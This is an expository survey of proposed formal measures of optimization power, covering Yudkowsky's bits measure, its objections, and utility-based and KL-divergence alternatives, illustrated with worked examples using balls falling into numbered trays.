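# Formal definitions and measures of optimization power

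## What it would mean to measure optimization

In mathematics, optimization means finding the input that makes a function as large or as small as possible. Writers on artificial intelligence, cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals) and the theory of agents use the word more widely, for processes that steer the world towards some outcomes rather than others. Evolution, a chess program and a person looking for work all optimize in this sense. Optimization power is any proposed number for how strongly a process does this. No formal definition has won general acceptance. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), counts finding such a definition among its core research problems. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define"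 on the podcast AXRP (2021).

A team of people builds a house from a blueprint. A computer program finds the square root of two by making a guess and repeatedly correcting it. Natural selection retains chance mutations that help organisms survive and reproduce, and over a few billion years it has produced rabbits. Billiard balls bouncing around a table obey the same laws of physics and eventually come to rest, but they do not seem to be heading anywhere in particular. What do the builders, the program and natural selection have in common that the billiard balls lack, and can anyone measure it?

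Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, considers what happens when someone interferes with a process. If someone comes at night and takes down a few walls of a house under construction, the builders put them up again the next day. If someone overwrites the current guess of a program that is improving it step by step, the next steps correct the error. But if someone moves one billiard ball a few inches to the left, the balls will probably stop in quite different places. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from prediction. Someone playing against the chess computer Deep Blue can be confident that it will win without being able to predict its moves, whereas predicting where billiard balls will stop normally requires working out every collision. Both observations seem right, but neither yet provides a numerical measure of optimization.

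### Whether, what for and how strongly

People want a theory of optimization to tell them whether a system optimizes at all, what it optimizes for, and how strongly, and they often conflate these questions. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky separates them by how an observer uses evidence. The observer needs some evidence to support the hypothesis that an optimizer is present, some to infer its target, and some to infer its power. The hypothesis is worth adopting only if it then explains enough of the remaining evidence to outweigh the complexity it added.

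A measure of optimization needs a target that was not taken from the result. Any particular string of thirty coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. Someone who sees the string and then declares it the goal can claim a one-in-a-billion success, even though only a fair coin was at work. The probability is correct but worthless as a measure of optimization. Dovetail lists this problem among its difficult cases, since one can declare any course of events to be exactly what the system was optimizing for. *Draft: Detecting optimization* (Alex Altair, 2023) therefore treats the target as an input to its measure of strength, which leaves finding the right target as a separate task.

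It is also possible to know a system's target without knowing how strongly it optimizes. A thermostat's dial shows the target temperature, but not how well the heating would cope with an open window in January. And a system's target can change while its strength stays much the same. Flint describes a robot that works to get a ball to the bottom of a valley. If someone flips a sign in the right part of its code, it works to put the ball at the highest point instead. He calls this retargetability, meaning how easily someone can make a system pursue a different target with its competence intact.

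### Outcomes, preferences and baselines

Most proposed measures use the same few elements, which can be introduced with a simple example. Suppose a ball drops at random into one of eight trays, numbered 1 to 8.

The outcome space is the set of all results under comparison, here the eight trays. Yudkowsky's example of designing a Toyota Corolla has a far larger outcome space, which contains every possible arrangement of the car's roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Only a minute fraction of those arrangements would make a vehicle of any kind.

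A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying how much better. In the tray example, higher-numbered trays are better. *Order-theoretic optimization*, also from Dovetail, explains that the ranking has to be transitive: if tray 8 beats tray 7 and tray 7 beats tray 3, then tray 8 beats tray 3. Yudkowsky points out that in evolution, gene variant A can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A, a cycle that no ordering fits. An ordering need not exist in anybody's mind. For example, "lower is better" ranks the positions of a ball in a valley.

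A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, so it records how much better one outcome is than another as well as their order. The sizes of these differences matter when outcomes are uncertain. An example from the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed formulas, has five states ranked from A (worst) to E (best) and a choice between two gambles. One offers a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D; the other offers a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone isn't enough to determine which gamble is better. If the states have utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected utility of 2.4. If E's utility is 10 instead, the ranking is the same, but the second gamble is better, with an expected utility of 6 against 2.4.

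Utilities have no fixed scale or natural zero because they are inferred from choices, which determine only the ratios of differences between them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Suppose a player is indifferent between tray 7 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of tray 8 and a 10% chance of tray 1. Utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 for trays 1, 7 and 8 describe that attitude. So do 100, 280 and 300, since 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 100 = 280. On both scales, the step from tray 1 to tray 7 is nine times the step from tray 7 to tray 8. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant (a positive affine transformation) preserves such ratios and never changes a choice. A measure of optimization that doubles when the utilities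 are doubled therefore partly reflects the choice of units, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* regards any such measure as very questionable.

The remaining ingredient is the baseline, the probability distribution over outcomes assumed to hold without the optimization. Some authors call it the default distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* interprets it as what one expects after either doing nothing or taking some default action. For a ball that falls at random, the baseline probability is 1/8 for each tray. If the apparatus leans so that trays 7 and 8 together catch half of all balls, getting a ball into one of them is much less of an achievement.

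### Bits, entropy and information

A bit is the unit of a base-two logarithm, and one bit corresponds to halving a probability or a set of possibilities. On the level apparatus, a ball reaches tray 7 or better with probability 2/8, which is two halvings, or 2 bits. On the leaning apparatus, the same outcome is 1 bit. In general, an event of probability p corresponds to log₂(1/p) bits. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so if two balls fall independently on the level apparatus, the probability that both reach tray 7 or better is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which is 2 + 2 = 4 bits. Logarithms also keep the numbers manageable, since 20 bits correspond to about one chance in a million. Yudkowsky's measure, the default meaning of "optimization power" in most of the literature, is in bits.

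Entropy is the average uncertainty of a whole probability distribution, also in bits. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability p times log₂(1/p). Eight equally likely trays have an entropy of 3 bits. If a mechanism guides the ball so that it lands in tray 7 or tray 8 with equal probability, the entropy drops to 1 bit. If the ball always lands in tray 8, the entropy is zero. Entropy also depends on which detailed states the observer treats as the same, a choice physicists call coarse-graining. Someone who records only "low tray" or "high tray" starts from 1 bit of entropy rather than 3.

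Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the randomly falling ball is in trays 5 to 8. Seeing whether the lamp is lit reduces an observer's uncertainty about the tray from 3 bits to 2, so the lamp and tray share 1 bit. A lamp that is wrong one time in four shares only about 0.19 bits with the tray. Mutual information matters for any controller that relies on a sensor, because the controller can respond only to what the sensor registers.

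Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence of P from Q is the sum, over all outcomes, of P × log₂(P/Q). Let P be the distribution for the guided ball, which lands in tray 7 or 8 with equal chances, and let Q be the baseline of 1/8 for each tray. Trays 7 and 8 each contribute ½ × log₂(4) = 1 bit, so the divergence of P from Q is 2 bits. The divergence of Q from P is infinite, because P gives zero probability to six trays that are possible under Q. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, and anyone who uses it to measure optimization has to choose a direction.

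None of these three quantities depends on which outcomes are better. A mechanism that sends every ball into tray 1 or tray 2 has the same entropy and divergence from the baseline as one that sends every ball into tray 7 or tray 8. To turn these quantities into measures of optimization, we have to reintroduce the preferences.

### Systems that settle

The discussion so far has covered outcomes and their probabilities, but not time. A dynamical system consists of a set of states and a rule that carries each state into the next. Some dynamical systems have attractors, which are states or small sets of states that the system tends towards from many starting points and then stays near. The target set is the small set of configurations a system tends towards, and the basin of attraction is the larger set of starting configurations from which it gets there. A perturbation is an outside change to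 the system's state while it is running.

Flint's square-root program adjusts an estimate x of √2 to reduce (x² − 2)², which reaches its minimum of zero when x² = 2. Each step subtracts one thousandth of the slope, 4x(x² − 2), from x. If the first estimate is 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and later estimates slowly approach 1.41421. If someone changes the estimate to 5 partway through, it comes back down to the same value.

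Flint describes the starting configurations as every number that the computer can represent, but the basin for the code he prints is smaller. An estimate of −1 leads to −1.41421, the other square root of two. An estimate of 0 stays where it is, because the slope there is zero. From 30, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the estimates grow without limit. Any starting value above 0 and up to 15 leads to 1.41421. A perturbation within that range changes only the intermediate estimates, but one that sets the estimate to −1 changes the final result. The program is also easy to retarget, since replacing the 2 with a 3 in the formulas makes it find the square root of three.

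### Test cases and rival views

Six cases, most of them already familiar in the literature, make good tests for any definition.

- A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from wherever on the slopes someone releases it.
- A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle from which it would otherwise spill or evaporate. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put this case forward as a challenge to some definitions of optimization.
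- A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set value and switches the heating on or off.
- The square-root program corrects its estimate step by step.
- In the best of n random draws, someone picks n candidates blindly, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score.
- In natural selection, organisms vary by chance, and the heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common.

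Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, would divide these into two classes, selection and control. Selection can generate and evaluate many candidates before settling on one, and natural selection is one of his examples. Control, as in a thermostat, acts on a single course of events and cannot try the alternatives.

The hope of measuring optimization comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that "information" was a vague word until Shannon gave it a measure, in bits, that applies in very different settings, and raises the possibility that optimization could get a similar unit. Five views of what optimization is compete as the basis for a measure. Yudkowsky identifies it with the improbability of an outcome as good as the one achieved, and Flint with robust convergence to a target set. Hubinger and his colleagues, in *Risks from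 Learned Optimization* (2019), reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally through possibilities. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby argued in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) that intelligence is basically selection, and he held that information limits what any regulator can achieve. Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) includes among its tools "counterfactual optimization", the idea that optimization is the difference a system makes to what happens.

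## Optimization as an improbably good outcome

Yudkowsky published his measure twice in autumn 2008, briefly in *Optimization* and at more length six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The measure requires a preference ordering and a baseline but no utilities, and it gives a result in bits. Most later proposals try to either fix this measure or replace it.

### Computing the score

The calculation has three steps. Rank the outcomes from worst to best, with ties allowed. Take the outcome that occurred and add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome that ranks at least as high, including the one that occurred. Then take minus the base-two logarithm of the total. If p is the baseline, x is the outcome that occurred, and y ≽ x means "y is at least as good as x", then

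OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), where the sum runs over all y ≽ x.

With eight equally likely trays, a ball in the second-best tray scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The best tray scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0, because every tray is at least as good as the worst one. Ties lower the score. A ball in tray 6, the third-best tray, normally scores about 1.4 bits, but it scores 0 if the person ranking the trays is indifferent between trays 1 to 6.

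Yudkowsky described counting the outcomes or, where there are infinitely many, integrating over a measure of the space. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the baseline probability in both cases, so 2 bits always means a one-in-four chance of doing this well by default. Altair had written the measure as an integral over a baseline in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), but he couldn't specify what would happen "in the absence of" the optimizer. The phrase could mean that the optimizer's matter is gone, is present but idle, or never existed.

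The maximum score depends on how likely the best outcome was anyway. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from coming up heads on its next flip. The AI could vaporize the coin and then build a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy) to power an endless search for signs that the coin still exists, and it would still score only about 1 bit. A mechanism that reliably sends every ball into tray 1 scores 0, which is the minimum for any process, however harmful.

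For a process with variable results, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes the average score. A mechanism that sends the ball into tray 7 or tray 8 with equal probability scores 2 bits for tray 7 and 3 bits for tray 8, so it averages 2.5 bits. The KL divergence of the same mechanism from the baseline is only 2 bits, because it leaves out the half bit that comes from luck within the top two trays.

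### What chance alone scores

The best of n random draws shows exactly how much of a score luck can produce. Suppose the baseline is continuous, so that ties have probability zero, and someone makes n independent draws from it and keeps the best.

For a draw from the baseline, let U be the baseline probability of doing at least as well. A draw lands in the top tenth one time in ten and in the top hundredth one time in a hundred, so U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The score is −log₂ U. The natural logarithm is easier to start with, because −ln U follows the exponential distribution with mean 1.

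The best draw has the smallest U and therefore the largest −ln U, so it corresponds to the last of n lamps to fail. While all n lamps are on, the first failure takes 1/n units of time on average. The next takes 1/(n − 1), because one fewer lamp is left, and so on down to the last lamp, which takes 1. The total is the nth harmonic number, H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits:

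Expected OP of the best of n draws = H_n / ln 2.

| Draws (n) | H_n | Expected score in bits | log₂ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.16 | 1 |
| 8 | 2.72 | 3.92 | 3 |
| 64 | 4.74 | 6.84 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 7.51 | 10.83 | 10 |

For large n, the expected score is about log₂ n + 0.83, so each doubling of the number of draws adds roughly one bit. A process that scores 10.8 bits therefore does about as well as someone who tries a thousand options at random and keeps the best.

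In the first row, a single random draw averages 1.44 bits even though it involves no selection. With the eight trays, a ball that falls at random averages about 1.09 bits. These averages are positive because the score can't go below zero, so bad luck never offsets good luck. A score of one or two bits from a single observation is therefore no sign that anything is optimizing.

Adding scores makes this worse, since a hundred random draws have an expected total of 144 bits. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* notes that scores for independent systems add up, and finds it odd that a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states scores 3 bits after one attempt and 6 bits after two, although it's the same machine. The commenter proposes calling the total the "optimization pressure exerted" and reserving "optimization power" for the expected score on one occasion.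 Dovetail makes a similar distinction but uses "optimization power" for the amount of optimization per unit of time.

The scores add up only if "at least as good" means at least as good in every part. Two balls in tray 7 then score 4 bits, because 4 of the 64 possible pairs have both balls in tray 7 or 8. If the owner cares only about the sum of the tray numbers, the pairs (6, 8) and (8, 6) are just as good as (7, 7). Six pairs are then at least as good, so the score drops to about 3.4 bits. With a single ranking over the whole series and a continuous baseline, a series drawn at random from the baseline scores 1.44 bits on average, no matter how many draws it contains.

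### Surprise and negentropy

Yudkowsky gives several interpretations of the number. The most direct is how surprising an outcome this good would be to someone who believed that no optimizer was present. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reply describes a robot that tidies a room. Its owner puts the chance of the room becoming tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048. Because the surprise is hypothetical, the robot scores 11 bits for tidying the room even if the owner knew all along that it would succeed.

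He also calls the score negentropy relative to a preference ordering. Negentropy is the amount by which entropy falls below a reference level. Guiding the ball into tray 7 or 8 lowers the entropy from 3 bits to 1, and this 2-bit drop equals the score of a ball in tray 7.

The total entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease, but its state can still improve relative to a preference ordering. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit of entropy to go elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about. On his account, optimization is possible because preferences depend on only some variables, so entropy can move from those to the rest.

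The comparison with entropy is limited because entropy belongs to a probability distribution, whereas the score belongs to a single outcome. Uncertainty about the outcome doesn't add to the score. For example, a mechanism that sends the ball into tray 5 or tray 8 with equal probability scores 1 bit or 3 bits, for an average of 2. Adding the one bit of entropy from not knowing which tray it will be would give the mechanism 3 bits, as much as one that hits tray 8 every time. Even the average is questionable, because it equates the gamble with a sure tray 7, and a preference ordering over trays doesn't determine whether the two are equally good.

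### The tail-area objection

Yudkowsky's remaining interpretation is that a high score is strong evidence for an optimizer. He writes that the score "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", the procedure for revising the odds of a hypothesis in light of evidence. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this looks like the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if only chance is at work. It is an area in the tail of a distribution, and so is the sum in Yudkowsky's formula. Bayesian updating instead requires a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual result if there is an optimizer divided by its probability if there isn't.

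An improbably good outcome can be evidence against the presence of an optimizer. The commenter supposes we know in advance that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome then counts against an optimizer, even though a random outcome would be that good only once in 1,024 attempts.

The trays are a small example of this. A ball in tray 7 scores 2 bits, which suggests that the odds that an optimizer was at work should go up by a factor of 4. The likelihood ratio is indeed 4 (½ divided by ⅛) if the optimizer picks tray 7 or tray 8 with equal probability. But it is 8 if the optimizer always hits tray 7, and zero if it always hits tray 8, which rules that optimizer out.

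The commenter allowed that Yudkowsky's interpretation might work if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits, but even then it works only in part. Suppose the baseline is continuous and an optimizer's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 bits. The probability density at 10 bits is 0.01 per bit with the optimizer and about 0.00068 per bit by chance, a ratio of about 15, far less than 1,024. Each further bit doubles the ratio, as Yudkowsky's interpretation requires. But below about 6 bits the ratio is less than 1, so a 5-bit outcome is evidence against this optimizer.

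*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) argues that the evidential interpretation is just Bayesian inference applied to a vague notion of an optimization process, and that it can't help identify, for example, the pace of AI development.

I think the objection succeeds against the claim about evidence but leaves the measure itself standing.

 

The tail area, rather than the probability of the exact result, measures how small a target the process hit, because every string of thirty coin flips is equally improbable.

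### Easy problems with high scores

Shane Legg, who was working on definitions of machine intelligence, raised a different objection in the discussion under *Optimization*. A tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to find if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope leading to the best point, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the structure is deceptive. Phil Goetz added the example of finding the shortest vector, where the best answer is always zero, however large the space is.

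As a one-dimensional example, suppose a program has to output the whole number closest to zero. If the allowed range is −500 to 500, the answer 0 is one outcome in 1,001 and scores about 10 bits. If the range is −500,000 to 500,000, the same answer from the same program scores about 20 bits.

Part of this comes from treating all outcomes as equally likely. If the baseline gives 0 a probability of one quarter, the answer scores 2 bits whatever the range. But this replaces one problem with another, because someone now has to justify the baseline.

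Even with a better baseline, an easy problem and a hard one get the same score if a random guess is equally likely to solve either. A comment under Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compares subtraction with satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Subtraction is trivial, while nobody knows an efficient method for satisfiability in general. If the two problems are set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success on both, a correct answer to either scores the same number of bits. The commenter objects that this makes a desk-calculator program as powerful as a machine that could solve an enormous class of hard problems.

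In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky replied to a similar case from a commenter called Toby, who compared two tasks that each have an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so the only solutions are all zeros and all ones, and finding either scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output has to be a music file that sounds nice. This task has far more solutions and so scores lower, but it seems much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it. For someone who could only try random strings and check each one with a black box, the first task would be harder.

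He therefore separates optimization power from difficulty and from what impresses people. Once Deep Blue's programmers had built it, they could win any number of games by pressing a button, but Deep Blue still had to optimize each game. He told Legg that the fair comparison is between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, the world champion it played, rather than between Kasparov and the programmers. He also counts a program that plays provably perfect checkers as a maximally powerful optimizer for that game, no matter how mechanical its method is.

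Legg was not persuaded, because Yudkowsky had offered the number as a way to quantify the power of a mind, and a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. Legg seems right, since the score measures a result, and inferring an ability from it requires further facts about the problem and the resources used to solve it.

Armstrong himself objected that a high score need not mean a much better result. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and such an AI is "not one to fear". One commenter called this a feature, since it shows only that the world doesn't allow much improvement in that direction. Another gave an example in which values run from 0 to 1 and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99, so the first bit guarantees at least 0.99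 and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. Both accepted that bits measure how highly a solution ranks rather than how much benefit it brings.

### Buttons, passwords and opponents

The score also doesn't depend on how a system reached its result. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two adjacent buttons, one that produces the best possible world by the agent's own standards and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but the scores are vastly different. For example, if one world in 2¹⁰⁰ is as good as the first button's and half of all worlds are at least as good as the taco's, pressing the first button scores 100 bits and pressing the second scores 1 bit.

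A baseline that takes the buttons into account removes most of the gap. Suppose that without the agent's judgement, each button would be pressed with probability one half. Choosing the perfect world then scores 1 bit, and choosing the taco scores 0. The other 99 bits came from the existence of the perfect-world button, for which the person pressing it deserves no credit. The commenter also considers this kind of repair, noting that a taco is more likely in Berkeley than in a desert, but claims that finding the right default distribution is basically the whole problem.

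A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* makes a similar point about people. A village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more optimization power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky can accept this because he doesn't equate intelligence with raw optimization power.

One reply to *How to measure optimisation power* grants that a simple algorithm can have immense optimization power when nothing opposes it, but argues that this power would drop close to zero if competent agents tried to derail it. It concludes that the score applies to a particular system, with its code, hardware and available power, rather than to an algorithm in the abstract.

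Whether opposition lowers the score depends on the baseline. Suppose a machine normally gets the ball into tray 8, which scores 3 bits, but only reaches tray 5 when an opponent keeps tilting the apparatus. Against the original baseline, it now scores 1 bit. But if the baseline includes the opponent, and without the machine the ball would reach tray 5 or better only one time in 64, the same result scores 6 bits. The 1-bit score measures how well things turned out, while the 6-bit score measures how much the machine achieved against resistance.

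### A measure rather than a definition

In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair replies to several of these complaints that Yudkowsky's formula measures optimization but doesn't define it. He defines a system as optimizing when its state moves up an ordering. He compares the formula to length, which measures how much of an object there is but doesn't define what an object is. *Order-theoretic optimization* makes the same distinction. An ordering is enough to determine whether a trajectory is going up, but comparing the strength of two trajectories typically requires more, such as a probability measure or a utility function.

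One commenter found the comparison with length unconvincing, because length seems to be a property of the object itself, whereas this score depends on somebody's probabilities. The separation also leaves the definition very broad. A ball rolling downhill moves up the ordering "lower is better", and so does a lucky draw after an unlucky one, in its own ordering. The measure also excludes little, since a bottle cap scores well if the water would probably have spilled without it.

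Still, the calculation can be changed to measure movement. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes Altair's most basic measure as the number of bits needed to describe how far up the ordering a state is. Subtracting the earlier state's score from the later state's score measures the movement between them. A ball that goes from tray 5 to tray 7 gains 1 bit, and one that goes back loses 1 bit, so harmful changes now count as negative. If both states are random draws from the same baseline, the expected change is zero, so chance no longer adds to the score on average. But the gain from tray 5 to tray 7 is 1 bit whether tray 7 is slightly better or a thousand times better, because the calculation still uses only rank.

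## Measures that count how much better an outcome is

A measure that uses only the ranking of outcomes can score a worse action above a better one when an action's outcome is uncertain. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gives an example with three outcomes that are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3. Another gives the worst and best outcomes equal chances, for an expected utility of 2. On Yudkowsky's measure, the first action scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, while the second scores 0 or 1.58 bits with equal probability, for a higher average of 0.79 bits.

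The gamble is also worse than doing nothing, because the baseline has an expected utility of 2.33. A random draw from the baseline averages 0.72 bits, more than the certain middle outcome gets.

Even without chance, the score is the same whether the outcomes a process missed were slightly or enormously better, as Altair noted in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*.

Yudkowsky had suggested a partial remedy in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Someone who knows the utilities and the likely consequences of each plan can calculate how improbable it is for a plan to have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's. This ranks the certain middle outcome above the gamble. But it needs a baseline over plans, and it uses only a plan's rank, so it still doesn't capture how much better one plan is than another.

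### Six requirements

*Optimisation Measures* looks for a number that depends on the baseline p, the distribution q that the action produces, and the utility function u. Write E_q[u] for the expected utility under q. The post lists six formal requirements:

- Continuity: small changes in p, q or u never make the score jump.
- Invariance under scaling: OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for every α > 0.
- Invariance under translation: OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) for every constant β.
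- Zero for no gain: OP(p, q, u) = 0 whenever E_q[u] = E_p[u].
- Strict monotonicity: if E_q[u] > E_r[u], then OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u).
- Convex-linearity: a gamble between q and r scores the average of their scores, weighted by their chances. In symbols, OP(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ)OP(p, r, u) for λ between 0 and 1.

A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should lead to insights that are hard to reach from utilities directly, as Shannon's information did with probabilities, and it shouldn't depend on outcomes that can't happen.

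The fourth and fifth requirements describe a measure of benefit rather than difficulty. A commenter imagines someone who cares only about income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, although the robbery seems harder to pull off. One reply was that perhaps only useful optimization should count.

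### Why only expected utility is left

The six requirements together allow only rescaled expected utility, and the proof is short. By convex-linearity, the score of q is the average, under q, of a score f(x) for each single outcome x. Strict monotonicity means that averaging f ranks all gambles exactly as averaging u does. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, f must then be a positive multiple of u plus a constant. The zero requirement fixes the constant, because f has to average zero under the baseline. What remains is

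OP(p, q, u) = (E_q[u] − E_p[u]) / s,

where s is a positive yardstick that may depend on p and u. The two invariance requirements mean that s has to double when the utilities double and stay the same when someone adds a constant to them.

The requirements are consistent only if they exclude utility functions that are indifferent between all outcomes. Otherwise, they would cover the function that is zero everywhere, under which every action has to score zero. Repeatedly halving all the utilities brings any utility function closer to this one without changing the score. By continuity, every score would then be zero, which contradicts strict monotonicity.

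The result doesn't determine which yardstick to use. *Optimisation Measures* suggests the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, which works only for people who agree on which of the two is better. The gap between the best and worst outcomes is always positive, but it changes if an impossible outcome is added that is better than the best or worse than the worst. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which measures how widely utility varies by default. Impossible outcomes don't affect it, and it meets all six requirements as long as utility is uncertain under the baseline. In the three-outcome example, the certain middle outcome scores 0.39 standard deviations and the gamble scores −0.20.

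*Optimisation Measures* calls its result "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can meet the six requirements and also be interesting, but it allows that a subtle yardstick might prove this wrong. Strict monotonicity alone forces any measure to rank the actions within one problem by expected utility. Using the standard deviation as the yardstick can therefore add something only when someone compares different problems. For example, making a one-in-a-million success certain scores about 1,000 standard deviations, while making a fair coin come up heads scores 1.

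### Growth rates and shares of utility

Altair's 2012 proposal measured optimization at each instant, using the rate E′ at which expected utility E changes. He wanted the score to have the same sign as E′. He also wanted constant positive optimization power to produce exponential growth in E, because he thought that optimization processes naturally improve themselves. E′ alone fails the second requirement, since a constant E′ produces only linear growth. E′/E meets it but fails the first, because it is positive when E is negative and falling. He tentatively settled on E′/|E|, though the absolute value felt ad hoc to him.

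The formula depends on where utility is zero. If expected utility is 100 and rises by 5 an hour, the score is 0.05 per hour. Adding 900 to every utility doesn't change any choices, but it lowers the score to 0.005. Altair suggested that utility might have a natural zero at the point where an optimizer has no resources and so can't do anything. A commenter answered that this confuses the value of the present world with the means of improving later ones. The commenter also preferred plain E′ and rejected the demand for exponential growth, which they thought should require growing optimization power.

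*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to keep both the bits and the utilities. In Yudkowsky's formula, it replaced the share of baseline probability with the share of baseline expected utility, counted from the worst outcome upwards:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_min) over all y ≽ x, divided by Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_min) over all y ].

Rescaling or shifting the utilities leaves this unchanged. But in the three-outcome example, the middle outcome scores 0 because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total. The best outcome scores log₂(7/4), or 0.81 bits, so the gamble averages 0.40 bits and still scores higher than the certain middle outcome.

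The measure also depends on u_min, even if the worst outcome is impossible. Suppose someone adds an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000. Measured from this new minimum, the three real outcomes are worth 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004. They carry nearly equal weight, so the differences in utility that the formula was supposed to include barely affect the score. The middle outcome now scores 0.58 bits and the best 1.58, the same scores as Yudkowsky's measure gives. Both posts claim that adding such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily small, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

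### Utility as description length

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, derived bits differently, from the length of a description. An efficient code gives common states shorter descriptions than rare ones, as Morse code uses a single dot for the common letter "e". In such a code, built for a model m of the world, a state x with probability m(x) takes −log₂ m(x) bits to describe. If the model makes finished houses more likely than piles of lumber, builders who turn lumber into a house shorten the description of the world.

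Any utility function over finitely many outcomes corresponds to such a model. Let m(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The average description length under q is then log₂ Z − E_q[u]. Since Z doesn't depend on the action, an action that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the average description length.

With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, Z is 1 + 8 + 16 = 25, and the three outcomes take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits to describe. The certain middle outcome takes 1.64 bits and the gamble averages 2.64, so the difference is one bit, the same as the difference in expected utility. If someone doubles the utilities to 0, 6 and 8, the preferences stay the same, but the difference becomes two bits. Wentworth pointed out that each utility function has a family of models, one for every scale. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes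 that these bits are just units of utility, and so can't provide a scale for optimization.

The equivalence is still useful because the average description length is the sum of the entropy of q and the KL divergence of q from m. An expected-utility maximizer can therefore be understood as making the world more predictable and making it resemble a particular model. On the original scale, the certain middle outcome and the gamble both have a divergence of 1.64 bits from m, so the gamble's average description length is one bit longer only because its entropy is one bit higher.

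One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suspected that real systems do have a scale, because they don't always choose the best option. A system might choose each option with probability proportional to 2 to the power of that option's utility, so it would choose an option one unit better twice as often. How often it chose each option would then fix the unit. Another commenter asked where this scale would come from, and nobody in the discussion had an answer.

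### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity. It starts from disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the world from the baseline, for better or worse. The optimization power of a result is the smallest disturbance that would have done at least as well. *Optimisation Measures* uses KL divergence for the disturbance:

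OP⁺(p, q, u) = the minimum of KL(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_q[u].

The measure gives no credit for changing the distribution more than is needed to reach the same expected utility. Suppose the utility of each of the eight trays is its number, so that the baseline's expected utility is 4.5. A mechanism that sends each ball into tray 4 or tray 5 with equal probability changes the distribution a great deal, but it scores zero because its expected utility is also 4.5.

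When expected utility falls, the post subtracts the size of the smallest disturbance that would restore it to the baseline. That size is the minimum of KL(q‖p′) over all p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_p[u].

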